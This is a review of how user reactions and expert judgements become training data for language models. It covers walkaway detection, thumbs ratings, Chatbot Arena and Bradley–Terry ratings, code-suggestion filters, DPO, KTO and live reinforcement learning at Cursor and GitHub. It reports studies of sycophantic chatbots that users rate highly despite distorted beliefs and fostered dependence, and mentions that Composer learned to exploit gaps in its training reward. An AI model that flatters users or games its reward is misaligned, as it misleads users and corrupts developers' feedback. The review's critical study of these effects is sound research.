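Walkaways are hard to identify from a transcript. Someone who asks for five gift ideas, likes the second and closes the window can look like someone who gave up. A conversation counts as a walkaway only if the last answer fell short of what the user needed, but the judge often has to infer that need from a single message.

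The judge's labels are also less certain than the reported agreement suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 per cent of labels, with a kappa of 0.84, but both worked from a short report instead of the conversation. The report listed signals that three language models had already marked, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Two judges given the same report will tend to agree even if it is wrong.

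When the judges read the conversations directly, kappa fell to 0.62 overall and 0.46 for invisible failures. The models were also inconsistent in marking some underlying signals, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.20 for unstated assumptions. Potts and Sudhof reviewed conversations by hand to design the categories, but they report agreement between language models, not between the models and human reviewers.

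The length of the conversations matters even more. In 63 per cent of them, the user wrote only one message and so had no later one in which to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell from 79 to 50 per cent. Their figures suggest that single-message conversations account for most invisible failures, though they argue otherwise. There were about 13,000 visible and mixed failures. If nearly all of these were in longer conversations, where half of failures were invisible, those conversations also contained about 13,000 invisible failures. That would leave about 36,000 of the 49,000 invisible failures in single-message conversations.

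The finding that most failures are invisible can hold even if the judge is fairly unreliable. If half of the invisible failures were false alarms, invisible failures would still make up 65 per cent of the remaining failures. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test an answer and see that it is wrong.

WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the chatbot ran mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To test newer models, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 write new answers. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent for the original answers to under 10 per cent for the newer models.

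Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers or could reply to them. The comparison is therefore much better evidence that failures became rarer than that users still fail to report them. The improvement may also be overstated, because Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own answers as well as those of other models and could have missed errors it was prone to make itself.

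### What positive ratings can reward

A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that has misled them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that strangers were spying on them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write all of a user's messages to a romantic interest. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025.

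The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in the flagged conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

| What Claude might distort | Thumbs-up rate where there was moderate or severe potential for harm | Thumbs-up rate where harm appeared to have occurred |
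|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The pattern for potential harm held across subjects, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal advice more generously than help with code. The difference in the last column probably depends on whether users noticed the harm. People who adopt a false belief usually don't know it is false, while someone who loses a friend after sending a message written by Claude may quickly regret it. But the researchers often identified harm to actions and value judgements from users' expressions of regret, so their definition of harm partly explains the low ratings.

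The study can't show that distortion caused the high ratings, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the labels, and more than 95 per cent of them were within one level of a human's label on a four-level scale. Labels that mix up "mild" and "moderate" would still meet that standard, but the comparison depends on the boundary between those two levels.

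Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the cause directly in three randomised experiments with 2,405 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two, people imagined being in a dispute, such as a quarrel over household chores, and read an AI response. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

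In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues describe a live chatbot that followed one of two instructions. The sycophantic version treated the participant's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, while the other treated it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and trusted the AI more. After the live chat, those who had spoken to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" than those who had spoken to the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They often described the sycophantic version as objective or fair. In one experiment, telling people that an answer came from an AI lowered their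 opinion of the answer but didn't reduce its influence on their judgement.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral answers as approval, so the experiments don't show whether participants liked flattery or disliked criticism. A chatbot that always condemns the user may also be less accurate than one that weighs both sides. Still, the results show that users can prefer an answer that makes them less willing to repair a relationship. Developers including OpenAI have used thumbs ratings in training, so this preference can influence the next model.

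### Side-by-side votes and the Bradley–Terry model

Side-by-side votes aren't affected by how generous or strict a rater is, because the user only picks the better of two answers to the same request. Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, has collected such votes since 2023. Visitors type their own requests and see the names of the two models only after voting.

Since most pairs of models meet only occasionally, the site needs a way to combine votes from many different pairs. It uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has a strength, and the probability that users prefer A to B is

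P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

Suppose users prefer model A to B in 60 of 100 votes, and B to C in 75 of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the strengths could be 4.5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The formula predicts that A would beat C in 4.5/5.5, or 82 per cent, of votes, even if nobody has compared them. When no set of strengths exactly matches the votes for every pair, the software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely.

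Leaderboards usually convert strengths into ratings, where the gap between two models is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Here A leads B by 70 points and C by 261. Small leads mean little to an individual user. A model with a 10-point lead would win only 51.4 per cent of votes, and it would take about 4,600 direct votes to distinguish that from an even contest with 95 per cent confidence.

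The formula puts every model on a single scale, so if programmers prefer model A and novelists prefer model B, the ranking depends partly on how many of each group vote. Ratings are also relative, so a model can rank first by giving wrong answers that are less bad than its competitors'. Potts and Sudhof note that voting sites ask people to act as evaluators, which leads them to use chatbots differently from people who need help.

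### Length and formatting

A voter may prefer an answer because it is longer or looks better organised, even if its content is no better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, measured this in Chatbot Arena votes by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = difference in strength + style effect × difference in style.

Length had by far the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249 for a difference of one standard deviation. This multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.28, so the longer answer would win 56 per cent of votes between two equally strong models. The coefficients for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages were only about 0.02 to 0.03.

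Style control ranks models by their estimated strength after accounting for these features. Suppose A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than B's. Length then accounts for about 43 points of A's 70-point lead, leaving 27. If both models' answers had the same style, A would win about 54 per cent of votes instead of 60.

In 2024, the style control correction lowered the rankings of GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini and raised those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models have replaced all four, but LMArena later made style control its default.

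Correcting for length and formatting can remove too much or too little. Some long answers win because they contain a necessary explanation, and users may reasonably prefer a clear list to a dense paragraph. But counting words and headings doesn't correct for a flattering tone or confident mistakes.

### The dispute over private testing

Developers can also influence a leaderboard by choosing which models to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Chatbot Arena's rules favoured a few large companies, which could test many versions privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30 per cent. Several of the researchers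 worked at Cohere, which develops competing models.

Testing many versions can inflate a score through luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to any developer. It said it listed scores only for released models, and it disputed the paper's simulations and several of its figures. It also argued that new votes after release would correct a score that was high by chance.

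That argument addresses the problem of luck better than the problem of selection. If one of the 27 versions does please voters more, perhaps because it is chattier, new votes will confirm its lead. A company that can test 27 versions is more likely to find such a model than one that tests two. Whether this is unfair depends partly on the leaderboard's purpose. If the leaderboard is meant only to measure which answers visitors prefer, the chosen version's rank is fair, but readers who take the ranking as a measure of general ability may be misled.

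The model on a leaderboard may also not be the one people can use. In April 2025 Meta announced a high rank for an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower when LMArena added it. LMArena updated its policies and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

### Return visits and time spent

Return visits avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on users stopping to give an opinion. They can also reflect whether an answer was still useful after the user left. But they are only loosely related to users' reactions to individual answers.

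Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with Meta's chatbot with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of returning. The same rise was associated with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-down. If half of users would otherwise return, 8 per cent higher odds would raise that share only to about 52 per cent. The researchers accounted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who give hearts may differ in other ways from those who don't.

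The connection was also weak at Google, where Nam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between the tone of programmers' messages over four weeks and whether they used the assistant at all in the next four. Tone accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in who returned. A frustrated programmer may come back because the assistant is still faster than the alternatives.

Sycophancy can also increase return visits. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chat said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the sycophantic version again for similar questions. The researchers measured intentions rather than actual visits, but a developer relying on return rates could easily mistake this effect for better advice.

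For a few users, frequent visits indicate dependence. Sharma and colleagues describe people who asked Claude what to do before almost every action, worried about reaching their message limit, and kept returning after saying they wanted to act on their own. If loyalty were measured by visits, these people would rank among the product's most loyal users.

Longer use can be a sign of trouble too. Negative conversations in Google's logs lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how long to use it, so heavy use may have contributed to the loneliness, or lonely people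 may have used the chatbot more. To distinguish value from dependence, a developer could ask returning users whether earlier advice had worked and check whether they had a new problem or the same one.

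## How do users' reactions become training updates?

A developer can train a second, smaller model on records of users' reactions to predict which outputs users will reject, then hide those outputs. This leaves the generative model unchanged. More direct methods change the generative model by training it to imitate corrected text, training it on comparisons of better and worse replies, or rewarding it according to what users do next.

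### Filters that hide unwanted suggestions

Early versions of GitHub Copilot seem to have had a filter for suggestions, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 per cent, Copilot showed nothing. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated how likely the user was to accept the suggestion.

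Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out where such a threshold should lie if the aim is to save programmers time. A programmer who sees a suggestion first has to wait for it and read it. With probability *p* the programmer accepts it and then spends some time editing it. Otherwise the programmer writes the code by hand, as if Copilot had shown nothing. Showing the suggestion therefore saves time on average only if

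*p* > (reading time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time).

Suppose a suggestion takes 1 second to appear and 4 to read, and the code would take 30 seconds to write by hand or 10 to edit. The threshold is then 5/20, or 25 per cent. If the code would take only 15 seconds to write and 5 to edit, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well enough to use the formula directly. Their best model of reading time explained only 13 per cent of its variation. They therefore predicted each suggestion's chance of acceptance and hid those below a fixed cutoff. The first stage of their filter uses only the programmer's code and recent behaviour, and can stop Copilot from generating a suggestion at all. If that stage's prediction is too uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second stage determines whether to show it.

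The researchers tested the filter on two weeks of logs from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions. One setting hid 25.3 per cent of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7 per cent of those. A more aggressive setting hid 52.9 per cent, of which programmers had rejected 91.3 per cent.

Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the aggressive setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5 to 45.6 per cent, which they expect to be an overestimate. From their figures, the rate works out at about 38 per cent. Of every 100 suggestions, programmers had accepted 22.5. The filter would have hidden 52.9, including about 4.6 (8.7 per cent of those hidden) that programmers had accepted, leaving 17.9 accepted suggestions among the 47.1 still shown. Programmers would therefore have lost about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. GitHub later added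 a minimal version of the method to Copilot, but Mozannar and colleagues note that only a study with users could show whether such filters make programmers more productive.

A separate experiment shows how much acceptance depends on things the logs don't record. Twenty-one programmers labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as checking it or thinking about their code. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predictions of acceptance from 62 to 84 per cent. Training that treats every rejection as a judgement of the code will therefore sometimes discourage correct code that appeared at a bad moment.

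Developers could also use predicted acceptance to choose between several suggestions, but this can favour fragments. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 Python problems with known solutions and used an acceptance predictor to score every opening portion of each solution, from the first token (a word or part of a word) to the whole. When the programmer's file already contained at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring portion covered no more than a fifth of the solution in over 60 problems, and was a single token in at least 40. The predictor was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, so programmers' preferences may not fully explain the bias.

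### Fine-tuning on text that users kept or corrected

The simplest way to change the model is supervised fine-tuning, with the user's final text as the ideal response. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe a dataset of *n* requests *x*, each with the model's draft *y* and the user's final version *y*′. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to maximise

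(1/*n*) × Σ log π(*y*′ | *x*),

where π(*y*′ | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the final text. If the retailer's clerk changes "14 days" to "30 days", training makes the whole corrected email more likely, including the sentences she left alone.

The method assumes that the final text is worth copying. In the earlier example, 120 of the 760 drafts that clerks accepted were bad, so fine-tuning on accepted drafts would also teach the assistant to repeat those errors. Misra and colleagues also point out that a user may only partly improve a draft. A clerk might correct the deadline but leave a rambling paragraph because she has no time to shorten it.

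The data must also resemble the situations in which the model will work. GitHub found this in 2025 when it trained the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predicts a programmer's next change in nearby code. GitHub first used pull requests as training data, but the resulting model was too cautious, often suggested nothing and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show the final code but not the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts or the moments when the model should suggest nothing.

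GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company. Fine-tuning on these sessions produced the first model to outperform ordinary ones, and a small, carefully selected set of edits worked better than a larger, less selective one. But fine-tuning showed the model good edits without explicitly teaching it what made an edit bad, so GitHub added reinforcement learning with a large language model as the grader.

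Users' reactions affected which model GitHub released. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month and runs A/B tests on the best ones, measuring how often programmers accept or hide the suggestions. Over the summer, nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the existing model before one succeeded in November.

### Preference pairs from drafts and edits

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from two replies to the same request, one better and one worse. An edit supplies such a pair without extra work, because the user has turned the worse reply into the better one. With the final text *y*′ as the better reply and the draft *y* as the worse, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

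loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*y*′ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*′ | *x*)) − log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*))]).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training began. The first ratio measures how much more likely the corrected reply has become since then, and the second measures the same for the draft. The logistic function σ turns the difference into a probability that the user prefers the corrected reply, using the Bradley–Terry model that leaderboards also apply to votes. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy.

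At the start both ratios are 1, so the difference between their logarithms is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the corrected email and halves that of the draft, then with β set to 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on the difference, so it can fall even if both emails become less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls by a larger factor.

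The model also learns nothing through DPO from a draft that the clerk sends unchanged, because the two replies are identical and the difference stays at zero whatever the model does. Fine-tuning does use unchanged drafts, which helps if the clerk checked them and does harm if she didn't.

Some evidence suggests that edits make better training pairs than ordinary comparisons. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on several kinds of pairs. Pairs made from revisions to a single highlighted passage outperformed pairs of separate answers that people had ranked. However, the models trained on revisions had first been fine-tuned on fully revised answers, and the model trained on ranked answers had not, which could account for part of the advantage. The dataset was also small, with 277 pairs for most methods.

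Misra and colleagues describe a third use for the same edit, which is to minimize the edit distance between *y* and *y*′. The developer trains a model to predict this distance for any reply, then uses reinforcement learning to find replies with a low predicted distance, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Unlike DPO, this method can learn from an unchanged draft, which has an edit distance of zero. But edit distance can understate a serious error, since correcting a wrong deadline takes only a small edit.

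Each method works best under different conditions, so Misra and colleagues propose training one model with each and letting live use decide between them. For each new request, the system picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α × √(log *t* / *N*),

where *t* is the number of requests so far, *N* is the number that this model has handled and α sets how much the system experiments. The second term favours models that the system has rarely tried. As evidence accumulates, it shrinks and the system mostly uses the model whose replies need the fewest edits.

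This combination did better than the individual methods on two writing tasks, but a program simulated the users. The mathematical analysis also assumes that the user has some chance of turning any draft into the best possible reply. A clerk who doesn't know the refund deadline may have almost no chance of doing so.

### Learning from thumbs without pairs

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually applies to a single reply, so DPO has no second reply to compare it with. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this kind of data, named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point and usually give more weight to losses.

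*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the formula in full. Let *r* = log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)), which measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began. Let *z*₀ be a baseline that measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the frozen copy. Then

loss for a liked reply = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))]

loss for a disliked reply = λ_U × [1 − σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))].

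Training lowers the loss by moving liked replies above the baseline and disliked replies below it. The function σ is steepest near the baseline and flattens on either side, so a rating has less effect the further its reply is from the baseline, which limits the damage from a mistaken click.

The weights λ_D and λ_U let the developer compensate for an imbalance between the two kinds of rating. If the retailer has 30 thumbs-down and 10 thumbs-up, it can give each thumbs-up three times the weight, so the two groups count equally. The weighting doesn't correct for who chose to rate. If only friendly drafts get a thumbs-up, the extra weight will push the assistant further toward friendliness.

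Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even when they split each preference pair into separate good and bad examples and discarded the record of which replies belonged together. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90 per cent fewer good examples. These experiments used older models and existing preference datasets, so they are weaker evidence about clicks in a live product. The researchers conclude that no single loss function is best in every setting.

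### Cursor Tab and live reinforcement learning

The methods so far can all use a fixed collection of past reactions. The developers of the code editor Cursor instead trained Tab, its code completion model, by repeatedly releasing new versions to users and learning from their reactions. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025, when Jain and two colleagues described the method.

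They wanted Tab to show a suggestion only if the user had at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The average reward is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10 per cent chance earns −0.15, so making no suggestion is better. The developer can set any other threshold *t* by using a reward of 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection. Tab's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

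Unlike a separate filter, this reward trains one model to decide both what to suggest and whether to suggest anything. The training uses a policy gradient method. A policy, in this sense, is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible action *a* a probability π(*a* | *s*) in each situation *s*. In one situation, the average reward is

*J* = Σ π(*a* | *s*) × *R*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum covers all possible actions and *R* is the reward. The gradient ∇*J* shows how to adjust the model's internal settings to raise this average fastest. Because ∇π equals π × ∇log π, averaging over situations as well gives

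∇*J* = average of [*R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇log π(*a* | *s*)].

For each action the model took, ∇log π is the adjustment that would make that action more likely. Training moves the model in that direction with a weight of 0.75 if the user accepted a suggestion, and in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.25 if the user rejected it. Making no suggestion has no direct effect, but it tends to become more likely when training makes a rejected suggestion less likely.

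The formula is correct only if the actions come from the current model. Suppose an update makes Tab stop suggesting closing brackets in some places and start suggesting whole functions in others. The old logs contain many reactions to brackets and few to whole functions, so an average over them doesn't describe the new model. Cursor therefore has to release each updated version and collect new reactions before the next update. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 updates a day.

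Jain reports that the new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher accept rate. If people used the editor equally with both models, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main difference was that users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. Cursor doesn't give the original accept rate, but if it was 30 per cent, users would have accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model and rejected 700. The new model would have made 790 suggestions instead, of which users would have accepted about 303 and rejected 487.

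A 30 per cent fall in rejected suggestions would help people concentrate. But it isn't evidence that the accepted code was more correct or lasted longer, and Cursor published no figures on either.

GitHub's results for next edit suggestions follow a similar pattern, although its reward came from an LLM grader instead of users.

| Release, compared with the previous model | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate at which programmers hid suggestions | Implied change in accepted suggestions |
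|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The last column multiplies the first two changes, assuming both are relative and usage was equal. Only the April release clearly increased the number of accepted suggestions. GitHub designed the May model to suggest less after some programmers complained of too many suggestions, but others had asked for a more assertive tool. A single threshold can't suit both groups, so GitHub is exploring a model that adapts to each programmer's reactions.

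### Composer and longer tasks

Cursor later applied live training to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 26 March 2026) describes the process. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated programming environments, but the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer. Training on real use avoids having to simulate that person.

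Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large amount of data.

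Jackson and colleagues report that, in A/B tests against Composer 1.5, agent edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less often, and the wait for a response was 10.3 per cent shorter. They don't give the number of users, the original rates, the margins of error, or how long an edit had to remain to count.

Without those figures, nobody outside the company can check whether the differences exceed chance. If 80 per cent of edits originally remained and the increase was relative, a test with about 7,300 independent edits per version would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Cursor probably had many more edits than that, though edits by the same user are not independent.

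The improvement is harder to interpret. Faster responses may have made users less likely to complain, even if the code was no better. The measures that improved are also close to the reactions Cursor trains on, so they aren't an independent check on quality. Cursor had to correct the training process at least twice because Composer had learned to exploit gaps in it.

Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents work alone for longer, but clearer because users will judge a finished result. With fewer reactions per task, Cursor would find it harder to tell which of the agent's many steps caused a good or bad one.

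### The dispute over conversational feedback

Follow-up messages contain more information than a click because users often explain what was wrong. Researchers disagree about whether these explanations help in training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu and colleagues took conversations in which users had complained, then used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new replies to the original requests. GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint in one version and only the request in another. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 of these replies.

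They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers to both. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations (higher is better).

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
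| Original replies that drew praise or complaints, using KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies where users had complained, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since training on its new replies to random requests also helped. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised MT-Bench scores further but lowered WildBench scores. KTO, which used only whether the reaction was positive or negative, also gave mixed results.

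Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users left unsaid may follow those requests less closely. For example, a user might ask for a chart and then complain that the vertical axis has no label. The new reply adds the label, but training pairs it with the original request, in which the user never mentioned one. The model may learn from this to include useful details or to add things nobody asked for.

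Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that automated judges miss the benefit. They had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback, and an LLM judge decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. In 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised the share of successful revisions from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26 to 53 per cent for a small one, Qwen3-8B.

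Yet when the same judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, it preferred the one written without feedback in 55 per cent of cases for the large model and 52 per cent for the small one. Even in cases where the judge had found in the first round that only the revision written with feedback made the repair, it picked that revision only 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one.

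These figures depend on the first round of judging, and the evidence for its accuracy on real conversations is weak. When people checked 65 of those verdicts, agreement had a kappa of only 0.24. The researchers don't report the raw agreement, which could be high despite the low kappa if nearly all the verdicts are the same. The verdicts may also favour revisions written with feedback, because the judge assessed whether a revision addressed the complaint rather than whether the complaint was right. If a user wrongly insists that a correct date is false, a revision that changes the date could count as a repair. And if the user writes only "That's wrong", the judge may be unable to tell whether the new answer is right.

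A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 500 difficult requests and damaged a strong model's answer to each in four different ways. For example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only inactive ones. They then generated feedback that correctly identified each error. The human check had a kappa of 0.81. Feedback raised the large model's repair rate from 86 to 96 per cent and the small model's from 49 to 81 per cent.

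Even here, when only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred the large model's repaired reply just 55 per cent of the time. It could recognise the errors in simpler comparisons, where it preferred the undamaged original to the damaged answer at least 96 per cent of the time. Revised replies may be harder to judge because they change many things at once. Revisions without feedback changed tone and formatting more, which seems to have drawn the judge's attention away from the remaining error.

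This experiment also gives some idea of how much a written correction adds to a simple thumbs-down. In the main test, the feedback explained the solution and raised repair rates by about 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. In a smaller test, with 100 requests per type of damage, feedback that only said the answer was wrong raised the rates by about 3 and 10 points, respectively.

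The strongest conclusion is therefore that accurate feedback helps a model repair a particular answer, and that an LLM judge can fail to detect the repair. How much feedback helps in real conversations is uncertain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did no training. They expect their findings to apply to it, but a model can use a correction in its context without learning anything that improves its answers to other requests. Judge bias does not easily explain all of Liu and colleagues' results, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and showing the complaints helped on one of them.

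In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model using replies that dissatisfied users. They draw on WildFeedback, a dataset of about 89,000 conversations, of which 12 per cent contained dissatisfaction and 5 per cent satisfaction. Their method uses DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The worse reply is the one that dissatisfied the user. The model being trained writes the better one after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. It writes new replies for each round of training, so they can improve as the model does.

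Before this training, the researchers warm-started each model on 491 pairs, each containing a reply that a user rejected and a revised reply that satisfied the user. The table shows the scores of two Qwen2.5 models after the warm start and after two rounds of DRIFT on the full dataset.

| Measure | Model | Original | After warm start | After DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench score | 7B | 48.7 | 49.1 | 51.7 |
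| WildBench score | 14B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 7B | 37.7% | 42.7% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 14B | 36.7% | 40.3% | 45.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | 7B | 39.7% | 42.1% | 42.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | 14B | 43.6% | 45.8% | 44.9% |

The WildBench gains came after the warm start and suggest that complaints can help even on complex requests. The AlpacaEval 2 results are less convincing. After correction for length, DRIFT scores 0.6 points above the warm start for the smaller model and 0.9 points below it for the larger one, so much of the apparent gain may come from longer answers.

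A rival method called SPIN, which trained models to prefer the replies that had satisfied users, did much worse. The smaller model's WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 37.9 after two rounds. Those replies came from older ChatGPT models and may have been worse than what Qwen2.5 could already write, so users' satisfaction with them in 2023 is a poor reason to train a newer model to imitate them.

DRIFT has a similar weakness on the other side of the pair, because nobody checks that the new reply is better than the one the user disliked. Wang and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that it often is. Their benchmarks also rely on LLM judges, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues found could miss a repaired error. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one with users' complaints and one without, and have experts check their answers for errors without knowing which copy wrote them.

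## How do experts' judgements become training data?

Experts can't judge enough answers to train a model directly. In one experiment described below, the model writes 16 answers to each of about 20,000 medical questions, or about 320,000 answers in one pass. A physician who spent five minutes on each answer would need nearly 27,000 hours. Developers therefore extend a small number of expert judgements to many more answers. They can have an LLM judge apply experts' criteria to new answers, train a model to predict which text experts would prefer, or turn the faults that experts find into training examples and tests.

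### Rubrics as rewards

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each training question has its own weighted criteria. An LLM judge marks criterion *j* as met (*c*ⱼ = 1) or unmet (*c*ⱼ = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = Σ(*w*ⱼ × *c*ⱼ) / Σ*w*ⱼ.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. The table applies these weights to three invented answers to the patient with chest pain from the earlier rubric example.

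| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asks about other symptoms | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids inventing a drug dose | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

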